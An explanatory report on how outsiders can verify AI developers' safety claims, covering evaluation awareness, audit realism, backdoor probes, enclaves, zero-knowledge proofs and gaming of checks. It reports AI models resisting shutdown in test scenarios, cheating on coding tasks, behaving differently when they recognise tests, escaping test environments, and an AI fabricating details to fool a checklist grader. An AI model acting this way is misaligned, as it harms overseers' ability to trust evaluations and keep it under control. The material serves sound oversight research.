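One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and also improved the seeds. Together these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. This figure covers only awareness that a model expresses in words.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. In tests of cheating on programming tasks, the judge chose the standard audits 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%.

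The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Evaluation awareness may have little effect on this behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Some situations look like tests even when the details are realistic. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, using real prompts and tools left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of genuine conversations in which users had made harmful requests.

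A later method asks the model under test to criticise each of the auditor's messages before the conversation continues. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that this tripled the rate for three of the four models tested, though it stayed below 50% for all of them. Two Claude models misbehaved slightly more in the realistic audits, and GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. A good result therefore isn't necessarily an act, but a developer can't rule that out just because the model never mentioned a test.

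Access to a model's internals allows a more direct check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six open-weight models and found that the activations of all six distinguish tests from real use. An auditor can look for this signal even when a model doesn't mention a test, and can try to suppress the signal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

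Adjustments to a model's activations need careful checking. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detected a backdoor's trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. Similarly, a signal that tracks whether a model is being tested may not be what changes its behaviour. Changing activations can also mislead the auditor. In AuditBench, for example, steering models towards honesty led to false confessions.

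Anthropic reports significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, some of which the model doesn't put into words. Outsiders can't look for that part because they don't have the weights.

### What open weights let an outsider test

The weights help more with some safety claims than with others.

| Claim | Check through an interface | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 98% of HR-1000 | Run the prompts, though unseen filters may affect the result | A fixed copy, with no filters around it |
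| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Run tests, though refusals may hide the ability | Further training to remove refusals, then a new test |
| The model has no backdoor | Guess possible triggers | Scanners that can find some kinds of trigger |
| The model behaves the same outside tests | Make the tests more realistic | A way to look for signs of awareness and try to suppress them |
| The developer removed dangerous biology from the training data | Question the model | Little, since weights don't list the training data |

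The second row is particularly important for open models. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined user could get it to do. An auditor can first train the model to stop refusing, then test it on dangerous tasks. If it still fails, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. The auditor has to avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill during this training.

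For the first row, a downloaded copy also avoids the problem Artificial Analysis had when an older model answered some of the questions it sent to Claude Fable 5. But the result applies only to that copy. If the developer also offers the model as a service, users need separate proof that the service runs the same weights, and the service's filters may make it safer than the download.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their most capable models, so outsiders can't run these extra tests on the models where they would matter most. A company can still privately give auditors it chooses some of the same access, as OpenAI did when it let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers switched off.

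## Can claims about unreleased models be verified?

Outsiders can verify some claims about a model they will never see. Existing methods can show that a fixed model got a particular score on a fixed test without revealing the model or the test. But trials so far have used models much smaller than the largest ones, and every method requires the public to trust somebody, such as a chip maker or the company that keeps the logs.

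Suppose the developer in the HR-1000 example reports the usual 98% but keeps its model and prompts secret. It can support that claim in several ways, which work best together.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits itself to those weights without revealing them. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A digital signature shows who published the hash, and a public log shows when.

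The same method works for a test. If the owner of HR-1000 hashes each prompt separately and publishes the list of hashes, it can later reveal 50 of the prompts and prove they were in the original set. It should add random characters to each prompt before hashing, because otherwise anyone could guess a likely prompt and check whether its hash is on the list.

A commitment stops people from changing a file unnoticed, but doesn't show that anyone tested it. Any further training changes the hash, so a new hash doesn't show whether the training corrected a small quirk or removed every refusal. A hash of the weights also leaves out the safeguards around them, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, could have the same hash despite their different safeguards. For a safety claim, the commitment should also cover the system prompt, the classifiers and the sampling settings.

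### Running the test on secure hardware

An enclave is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This signed evidence, called attestation, shows which program is running. If the program is an agreed safety test, the enclave can also sign the score.

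In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The enclaves had little memory and couldn't use a graphics processor, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | Toxic replies |
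|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, but the lack of a graphics processor raised it far more. Schnabl and colleagues report that running without a graphics processor cost 21.7 times as much as running with one, a figure that excludes the enclave. The full prototype cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. If the replies to HR-1000 came to 300,000 tokens, the prototype would take about 45 hours and cost about $17, compared with 25 minutes and 36 cents on the graphics processor.

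Compression also means that the tested model may not be the one in use. In this design, a developer can have the compressed model audited and then serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was derived from the full one. The record is accurate, but the two models' MMLU scores differed by more than seven points, and nothing guarantees that they refuse the same requests.

Newer enclaves include graphics processors. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in one of these enclaves. The evaluators were AVERI, an AI auditing institute that used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. *Double Blind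 Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead and reports that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

Each side also wanted to hide some of its code. The intended solution lets the owner black out parts of the code while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. AVERI went ahead knowing that this didn't fully work for Gemini, because its software relies on proprietary Google components that would have taken too much engineering to remove.

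An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude. But in this trial, Google both developed the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google a good deal, so the trial is weak evidence that the method would stop a dishonest developer. Running the model in another company's cloud would be a better test.

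The attestation didn't cover a safety score either, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The trial showed that a secret test can be run on a secret model, but the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

The largest models are harder to test this way. The trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them just to hold its weights. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held in May, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for models of that size. It also warns that they offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters when the developer owns the building. *A system overview for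 near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes a design that relies on repeating computations on separate machines and physically monitoring the equipment, so that the two sides don't have to trust a common chip.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. For a language model, the developer first commits to the weights, then supplies each reply with a proof that the committed weights give that reply to that prompt. The proof software turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations, and the checker tests them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a way to tie the proof to the commitment: the software computes the hash of the hidden weights inside the proof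 and makes only the hash public.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) packaged such proofs into certificates of a model's score on a whole test in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Cost was the main obstacle for large models, but it has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for 6.4 cents. The proof takes 92.5 seconds, which is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable suits open models because its proofs leak some information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

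Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. If each prompt in HR-1000 and its reply fitted together into FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens, proving all 1,000 would take about 2.6 hours and cost roughly $5 at $2 an hour. The cost is low partly because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token per window, and its option for checking a whole reply applies a looser standard. Many agent tests involve far more text than the window can hold.

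The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one most companies serve. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Sable and FlashProve use exact integer arithmetic instead. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg found only small losses on general benchmarks for two related models, but didn't test refusals, where one different word near the start of a reply could change whether the model refuses. A developer would have to serve the integer version or show that both versions refuse equally often.

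In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking random parts of the original computation, allowing for rounding. The method is meant to catch a provider that secretly saves money, for example by switching to a smaller model. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This is a serious gap for a refusal test, because a developer could make every reply start with "I can't help with that", let the real model continue for a few sentences, and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive and might still allow the trick in longer replies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses random sampling to reduce the cost of full proofs.

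The software that makes and checks the proofs must also be sound. In 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had found a very efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common kind of encryption. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm then exploited bugs in Google's code to "prove" an even better result without any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But an AI developer that found such a bug first could use it to certify a false safety score.

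### Supervised access

A company can also let an auditor's program run next to its private files. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that most outside assessors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Supervised access can go further without handing over the weights. PySyft, the software used in the Gemini trial, supports the following procedure:

1. The company supplies a mock version of the model or data with nothing secret in it.
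2. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock version.
3. The company reviews the program and approves it.
4. The program runs on the real files, and the auditor receives only the agreed results.

An auditor's program could help check claims that depend on internal records, such as OpenAI's comparison of misbehaviour on its own coding tasks. The program could recount the flags without anybody outside OpenAI reading the tasks, which would be a level 2 check on the five-level scale.

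The auditor still has to trust that the company runs the approved program on the real files. An enclave can attest to which program ran, and a hash can show that the files haven't changed since the company committed to them, but neither can show that the files were complete. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* warns that a checker who sees only data chosen by the other side can be misled by cherry-picking and decoys. The company can also refuse to approve a program that might embarrass it, unless the auditor has a legal right of access.

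OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. The trial used only public material: the old open model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset. Two years later, Google and its partners used PySyft on assets that each side wanted to keep secret.

### From commitment to public certificate

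The protocol below applies the main steps from Schnabl and Trask's designs to HR-1000 and adds a few safeguards. An outside auditor now writes the prompts.

1. The developer hashes the weights, system prompt, classifiers and settings, then signs the hash and posts it in a public log.
2. The auditor then chooses 1,000 prompts and logs a hash of the prompts, the grader and the scoring rule. The auditor also logs how many runs there will be.
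3. One of them starts an enclave, and both check that its attestation matches the software they agreed on.
4. Both send their files in encrypted form. The enclave hashes the files and stops if they don't match the log.
5. The enclave runs the prompts, grades the replies and counts 980 refusals.
6. It signs a certificate with the score and the hashes of the model, test and software, and posts it in the log.
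7. When the model goes into service, an enclave attests to the hash of the model behind each reply, so that users can compare it with the certificate.

| Possible cheat | What limits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submits an unusually cautious model and sells another | Step 7 | Without attestation in daily use, customers can't tell |
| The developer trains the model on the test | The order of steps 1 and 2 | The auditor may reuse prompts that have leaked |
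| The auditor picks easy prompts or a lenient grader | Step 2 stops later changes | The choice may have been bad from the start |
| Someone repeats the test and publishes the best run | Steps 2 and 6 | A run may stop before it produces a certificate |
| The developer tests many models and submits the best | Secret prompts | The developer can practise on similar prompts |

Step 7 is the hardest because it needs attestation for every reply, not just for one test. Without it, the certificate may describe a model that nobody uses. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the Gemini trial had no step to confirm that the tested weights were the ones serving Google's customers. According to FAR.AI, researchers at the May workshop thought current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running. Such proof would also help developers detect tampering with their own systems.

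Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score less than choosing the best of several models. If a model's true refusal rate is 98%, the best of ten runs of HR-1000 would average about 987 refusals, less than one percentage point above the true rate. Versions of a model can differ by far more than that. Trask and colleagues cite a study which found that one leading AI company had privately tested 27 versions on a public leaderboard and published the top score. A certificate for the top-scoring version would still be valid. Secret prompts are a good defence, because a developer can't practise on a test it has never seen. But a developer that owns the test can practise on it as often as it likes before step 1, and the log won't show this.

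In PySyft's design, whoever starts the enclave can switch it off before a run finishes. The log should therefore record the start of every run, and readers should treat a missing certificate as a bad sign until someone explains it.

Brundage and colleagues call verification "treaty-grade" if it would hold even when the audited company took every opportunity to deceive. The protocol above would not meet that standard, mainly because it relies on the chip maker and because nobody can log what the developer did beforehand.

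### Is a safety test like a software build?

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compared safety tests to reproducible software builds in a proposal called *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a reproducible build, programmers publish their source code and exact instructions for turning it into a finished program, and anyone who follows the instructions gets an identical file. Trask and colleagues point out that one person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. So users can benefit from the check without doing it themselves.

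This model works well for the software in safety tests, since the harness, the scoring code and the enclave's operating system can all be reproducible. They need to be, because attestation gives only a hash, which means little unless somebody can connect it to code that people have read. The Gemini trial fell short here too, because outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open, but the builds include private signing keys.

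The comparison is weaker for the test results because honest runs of HR-1000 vary a little, so one mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. Exact integer arithmetic of the kind Sable uses would make the results identical but reduce accuracy somewhat. A simpler option is to save the replies and make only the scoring reproducible. Everyone who reran a fixed scoring program on the same 1,000 replies would then get the same count.

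Secrecy is a bigger difference. Reproducible builds work because any programmer can repeat them, while only a few approved auditors could rerun a secret test on a secret model. Having several independent organisations run the test and publish their results would recover part of the benefit. Even then, every rerun would repeat the grader's mistakes, just as every rebuilt copy of a program contains any bug in its source code.

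### Can verification undermine accountability?

Paris and colleagues are much more pessimistic about technical verification. To verify a claim with cryptography or statistics, researchers first have to turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that existing methods make systematic errors in this step. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public then trusts them too much.

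There is good evidence for the loopholes. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that a cryptographic audit could certify as more than 99% accurate on the audit data, although it was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The proof was valid, but it covered only the audit data. In HR-1000, the equivalent would be a model that refuses the 1,000 test prompts and helps with most others.

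Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found that a provider can also hide a small model inside the structure of a large one by filling the rest with weights that do almost nothing. The provider can then prove that its replies came from the large model it advertised, while doing only the small model's computation. This matters less for a refusal test, since the replies do come from the committed weights, but it would matter if a law or contract treated a model's size as a sign of its capability.

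These attacks show that a valid proof can support a misleading claim, but without verification the public has only the developer's word, which is easier to fake than any of these proofs. Some loopholes can be closed. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions and a protocol that meets them, and the HR-1000 protocol makes it harder to train on the test because the developer must commit to its model before the auditor picks the prompts.

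The other half of the argument, that verification leads people to trust developers too much, depends on how people interpret certificates, which Luck and Gong's experiments didn't test. Gong and colleagues do cite explanations of these proofs from the hardware company Ledger and the data provider CoinGecko that wrongly imply the proofs confirm a model's size. If specialists in cryptography make that mistake, customers and journalists probably will too.

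The wording of a certificate therefore matters. An accurate certificate for HR-1000 would show that a model with a specific hash refused 980 of 1,000 prompts, as judged by a named grader, and would identify who chose the prompts. If the developer shortened this to "independently verified as safe", the cryptography would make a claim that nobody had checked seem more credible.

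## Does a passed check show that a model is safe?

A passed check can show that a developer reported a result accurately. It shows that the model is safe only if the result is good evidence of safety, which depends on how much the developer claims. If the developer claims only a score on one test, checking the score is nearly enough to verify the claim. But when the developer claims that a model is unlikely to escape human control, much of the important evidence is about things that no test of the released model covers.

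### From a score to a claim

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a refusal test would be a poor measure of safety if a model could pass it by refusing every request that mentions chemistry. Such faults are common. According to The Decoder, a review of 445 benchmark papers found problems with definitions, task selection or statistics in nearly all of them.

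*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which the policy brief from Stanford HAI summarises, treats construct validity as one of five kinds of validity. Its main point is that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A claim needs more support the further it goes beyond what the test measured, so a score that is good evidence for a modest claim can be poor evidence for an ambitious one.

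The brief applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that the model can answer such questions in specialised fields generally, a developer would also need to test it on subjects like medicine and engineering, including with open-ended questions. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

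One narrow claim in Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A broad claim in the same card is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, including loss of control, is low. The table applies the five kinds of validity to both claims.

| Validity | Question | Mythos 5.1 beats Opus 5 on ExploitBench | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low |
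|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the evidence cover all relevant cases? | Yes, since the claim is only about this test | It would have to cover use inside Anthropic too |
| Criterion | Does it agree with a standard people already trust? | The claim doesn't need one | No such standard exists yet |
| Construct | Does it measure the property claimed? | Yes, if the two models ran under comparable conditions | Good behaviour in a test can have other causes |
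| External | Does it hold in other settings? | The claim doesn't go beyond the test | It must hold in situations nobody has tried |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Little, unless readers take it as a measure of hacking ability in general | Anthropic may release a model because of it |

Even the narrow claim needs some care. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post from May 2026, concludes that only two of the models in a table of programming scores in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card can be compared with each other. Running the same procedure on every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out in a discussion of attacks on AI models. If one model refused half of the hacking tasks and another refused none, the first model's score would partly reflect its willingness to do them, while the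 second's would mostly reflect ability. An auditor with the logs and both models could investigate these problems.

### What "low risk" rests on

The broad claim is much harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument for it into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It also lists limitations, including that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

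Software could check some of this. For instance, Anthropic evaluates the automated monitors that watch its internal use of models, and an outside program could recount those results from the logs. But another of the eight claims, that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, has no experiment to rerun. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is a sensible extra check, but it shouldn't count for much by itself, because a Claude auditor rejected few of the Claude models' results in ReproBridge.

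Anthropic's risk rating has changed without any test score obviously causing the change. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Fable 5 from "low" risk to "very low", to match a later section. A consistency check could find that mismatch in seconds, but it couldn't determine which rating was right. By September, Anthropic rated Fable 5.1 "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

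Those disclosures probably include the ones Holz discusses in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had revealed that research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that outsiders had no way to discover or verify it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents of this kind, because they happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend not only on the model but also on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

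A short calculation shows how little a verified pass can be worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would seriously misbehave in some real situation. A safe model always passes the test, but an unsafe one also passes 90% of the time, perhaps because it recognises the test. (According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic has said little about how such recognition changes its latest model's behaviour.) After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is

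0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

If only 20% of unsafe models passed, the figure would fall to about 1%. An auditor who confirms the score beyond doubt rules out a reporting mistake but doesn't change the 90% pass rate among unsafe models. Only a better test or a different kind of evidence can lower that rate.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes other kinds of evidence. An assessor would analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have hidden signs of worse misalignment, whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Much of this needs access to the developer's records and staff.

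### The case for checking anyway

Automated checks can be worth running even if they don't prove that a model is safe. BenchGuard audited 50 test tasks for about $6, and many of the checks described earlier cost even less. Anyone with the files can repeat them, so the public doesn't have to rely on one auditor's word. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* offers mathematics as the example to follow. When an OpenAI system solved ten open problems, anyone could download its machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes. The comparison makes safety testing look easier to verify than it is, because a mathematical claim can be written in the same formal language as its proof, while nobody has yet formalized a claim like "low risk of catastrophe" in this way.

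Checks also remove false evidence. If a grader has counted 50 harmful replies as refusals, fixing it improves every later argument that uses the score, whether or not the test measures what it is meant to measure. This seems the best reason to run checks. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* warns against ignoring evaluations as well as against trusting them, and faulty scores make both mistakes more likely.

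Finally, an author who knows that somebody will check a claim has a reason to state it precisely. The checklist that Dong and colleagues used at the STAI-X conference required authors to state how closely a rerun should match each result and, if outsiders couldn't fully reproduce it, to explain why. Dong and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented paper that reports root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60, with a tolerance of 0.001. The author's command runs but gives 0.64 and 0.36. These are the squares of the published figures, so the code evidently omits the square root. Without the declared command and tolerance, a checker would have found it harder to decide whether the difference mattered.

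OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations of AI models separates three kinds of claim and describes the harness and evidence each one needs. A model that never completes a task in a simple harness may finish it in one that saves its progress and retries failed actions, so failure in the simple harness is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

How much checks improve claims probably depends on what happens to people who fail them. The conference checklists that Coakley and colleagues studied had little visible effect. At STAI-X, where unresolved problems kept papers out of the proceedings, all ten teams with problems updated their code. The two cases differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a voluntary format for safety claims would achieve less than one with consequences.

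### Are there claims to verify?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification is premature. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

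Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence. They would form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so readers could reach their own conclusions. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, and independent scientists could help set standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly investigator.

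Anthropic's eight numbered claims are a partial counterexample, since they are at least structured. But several are worded in terms such as "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated", so a reader who wants to refute them has to work out what would count as evidence against them. Cotra's criticism holds for the claims as worded, but it applies less to the more specific results that support them, such as a monitor's error rate. A company could make its broad claims easier to check by listing the results each one depends on.

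Published evidence can't always be checked. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and its report describes the methods in an appendix but leaves out METR's prompts and code. Cotra presents this as a good approximation to transparency, and it may well be, but the report would still fail a strict artifact check at level 1.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of outside evaluations useful, now that leading AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. Two earlier cases show the difference between access and evidence. SecureBio published what it found in GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody published a score from the secret test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If a company announces only that "independent experts had full access," it has described the evaluation procedure, and the public still learns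 nothing about the model.

Both sides want companies to publish more specific evidence, and neither has to believe that a passed check certifies a model as safe. UK AISI, which runs many such tests, thinks the science is too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but still sees them as a critical part of encouraging companies to improve safety.

Supporters and sceptics of automated checks disagree mainly about what to do first. Supporters expect that demanding verification will lead companies to make better claims. A sceptic can reply that companies will publish whatever is easiest to verify and that auditors will spend their time checking it. It makes sense to start checking claims about refusal rates and benchmark scores now, because they are already fairly precise. For loss of control, Cotra's order looks right, because even a perfect audit of today's published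 claims would leave most of the important questions open.

### What no program can decide

There is also a mathematical limit on what checkers can guarantee. A behavioural property of a program depends only on what the program does with its inputs. For example, "never prints the word LAUNCH" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

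The proof builds on an earlier result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints LAUNCH. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs P with P's output hidden.
2. If P finishes, it prints LAUNCH.

Q prints LAUNCH if and only if P finishes. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and since this works for any P, the checker would do what Turing proved impossible. For most other behavioural properties, the second step changes so that Q goes on to behave like some program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever without output already has the property, Q behaves like one that lacks it.)

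The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about arbitrary code. A checker can still be right about most of the programs it is given and return "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't apply to many of the checks in an audit. Checking whether a file exists or a number matches a log only requires inspecting the files, and a rerun of HR-1000 with a time limit always ends.

Finding bad behaviour is also easier than ruling it out. If a program prints LAUNCH on some input, a search that keeps trying more inputs, and runs each one for longer, will eventually find such an input, which settles the question. If the program never prints LAUNCH, the search may go on forever without showing that the program is safe. Rice's theorem therefore limits guarantees much more than useful detection.

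Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a language model by itself. The model accepts a limited number of tokens and writes a limited reply, so in principle someone could test every input. In practice this is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. The theorem applies more closely to an agent that writes and runs its own programs, though still not strictly, because real computers have limited memory.

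Engineers often write software in a restricted form so that proofs about it are manageable. That would be realistic for the part of a harness that counts refusals and divides by the number of prompts. But a language model is a vast set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and proving that it never helps with harmful requests would first require an exact definition of "harmful".

### Writing for the checker

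A check can also lose its value because people know about it. People who are judged by a metric start to optimise for the metric instead of the goal behind it. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this about monetary policy, and *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) applies it to AI governance. A company that knows which fields an auditor reads can fill in those fields well and change nothing else.

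In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 assistant they built for the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The assistant read a paper along with its authors' answers to the conference's 15-question checklist and their short justification for each answer. For each question, it gave feedback and marked the answer as either fine or needing improvement. Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and more than 70% of those who filled in a survey afterwards found it useful. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52 respondents) and too strict (14 of 52).

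The tool was meant to help authors before they submitted, but conference organizers might be tempted to use something similar to vet papers. So Goldberg and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, attack it by rewriting only the justifications, not the papers. GPT-4o made three attempts at each justification, using the assistant's feedback every time, and kept the version that scored highest. Goldberg and colleagues then had the assistant score those versions three more times each, so that a lucky score in an earlier round wouldn't count as a success.

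Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, although the text of the papers had not changed. Some of the gain may have come from clearer explanations of what the papers actually contained. But the attacker also described hardware that was not in the paper and made up a placeholder web address for a code repository, and the assistant accepted both.

Real authors may have done something similar without meaning to deceive. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, and in 39 they changed the justifications. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Where authors changed a justification, the verdict improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time. Where they changed neither the answer nor the justification, it improved 7% of the time and got worse 12% of the time. The sample is small and some authors may also have improved their papers, so this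 is only weak evidence that longer explanations get better verdicts from the assistant.

GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would probably be harder to fool with a placeholder address, but authors also have better models for rewriting. The same weakness could matter for a system card, where a developer can explain at length why a missing test was unnecessary. An auditor should consider such explanations, because some are true, but it should also check them.

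### Making a check harder to game

The simplest defence is to check the artifacts themselves. The assistant read only the paper's text and never followed links, so it couldn't know that the repository was invented. A few lines of code to open the link would have shown that it didn't exist. A developer can describe a nonexistent test in one sentence, but producing 1,000 convincing transcripts takes far more work, and getting the claimed results from a rerun on the real model takes even more.

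Auditors can also keep part of the check hidden. Suppose an auditor holds back 200 prompts written in the same way as those in HR-1000. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests in general should refuse about 196 of them, give or take four. If it refused only 180, the developer had probably tuned it to the public prompts. Hidden prompts become less reliable with repeated use. The attack on the checklist assistant worked through repeated feedback, so an auditor should limit how many attempts a developer gets and how much it learns from each.

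Choosing claims at random has a similar effect without any secret material, because the developer doesn't know which claims the auditor will check and can't prepare for them. If a card contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and the auditor can reliably detect a false one, checking five at random gives a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim. Checking 20 raises the chance to 90%.

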